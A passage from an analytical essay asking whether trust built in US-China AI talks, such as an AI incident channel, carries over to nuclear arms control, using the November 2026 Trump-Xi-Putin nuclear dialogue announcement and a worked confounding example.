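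One case cannot show how closely a state's intentions on different issues usually match. But a match was more likely than usual in this case, because Gorbachev was making the largest concessions of the Cold War. If Soviet conduct on missiles was a poor guide to Soviet intentions on biological weapons even then, conduct in an AI dialogue where neither side has yet given up much is unlikely to be a better guide to intentions on other issues.

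### Why two agreements close in time do not prove transfer

On 19 November 2026 Trump and Xi discussed human control of AI and, together with Putin, announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Observers had doubted that China would agree to nuclear talks, according to WFTV. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi's statement also left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep nuclear cuts. The AI talks may have made China readier to discuss nuclear weapons, but these events alone don't show that they did.

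The same pattern could appear without any transfer of trust. Suppose, as another invented example, that relations between two rivals are good in half of all years and bad in the rest. In a good year, they have a 50 per cent chance of an AI agreement and, independently, a 50 per cent chance of a nuclear one. In a bad year, each chance falls to 5 per cent. They will then reach a nuclear agreement in 46 per cent of the years with an AI agreement and 21 per cent of the years without one. The difference arises because good relations make both agreements more likely, even though neither agreement affects the other.

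Other explanations also fit the events in Shenzhen. Xi was hosting the summit and had reason to want a success. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arms had expired in February, which gave all three governments a new reason to talk. One side may also have traded a concession on one subject for one on another, which would not require either side to change its beliefs about the other. And the nuclear announcement may not amount to much, since the joint statement set out no steps towards limits. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, told the Associated Press that "diplomatic theater and photo opportunities" would not be enough.

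In the best-known sentence of the announcement, the three leaders affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, words that Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on at Geneva in 1985. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* says that the original declaration helped create the conditions for the INF Treaty and START. It may have, but the order of events is not enough to show this. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France issued the same words in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

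Better evidence of transfer would come from records of what officials believed, though these will stay secret for years. Suppose an American estimate of China's nuclear intentions became more favourable after China reported an AI accident. If nothing relevant had happened in the nuclear field, and the analysts cited China's report as their reason, the change would be hard to explain except as a transfer of trust.

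Until then, an observer can look at which issues improve. If trust is spreading from AI because of shared motives, issues that resemble AI should improve most, and accident prevention should improve before arms limits. If the two countries are merely getting on better, or their leaders want a good summit, unrelated issues should improve just as much. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed on the AI incident channel and on a memorandum about crisis communications between their armed forces, which could be a sign that trust is spreading. But CBS News reports that at the same summit they extended their trade truce and continued work on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods, and that China agreed to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal, which trust about AI accidents would not explain.
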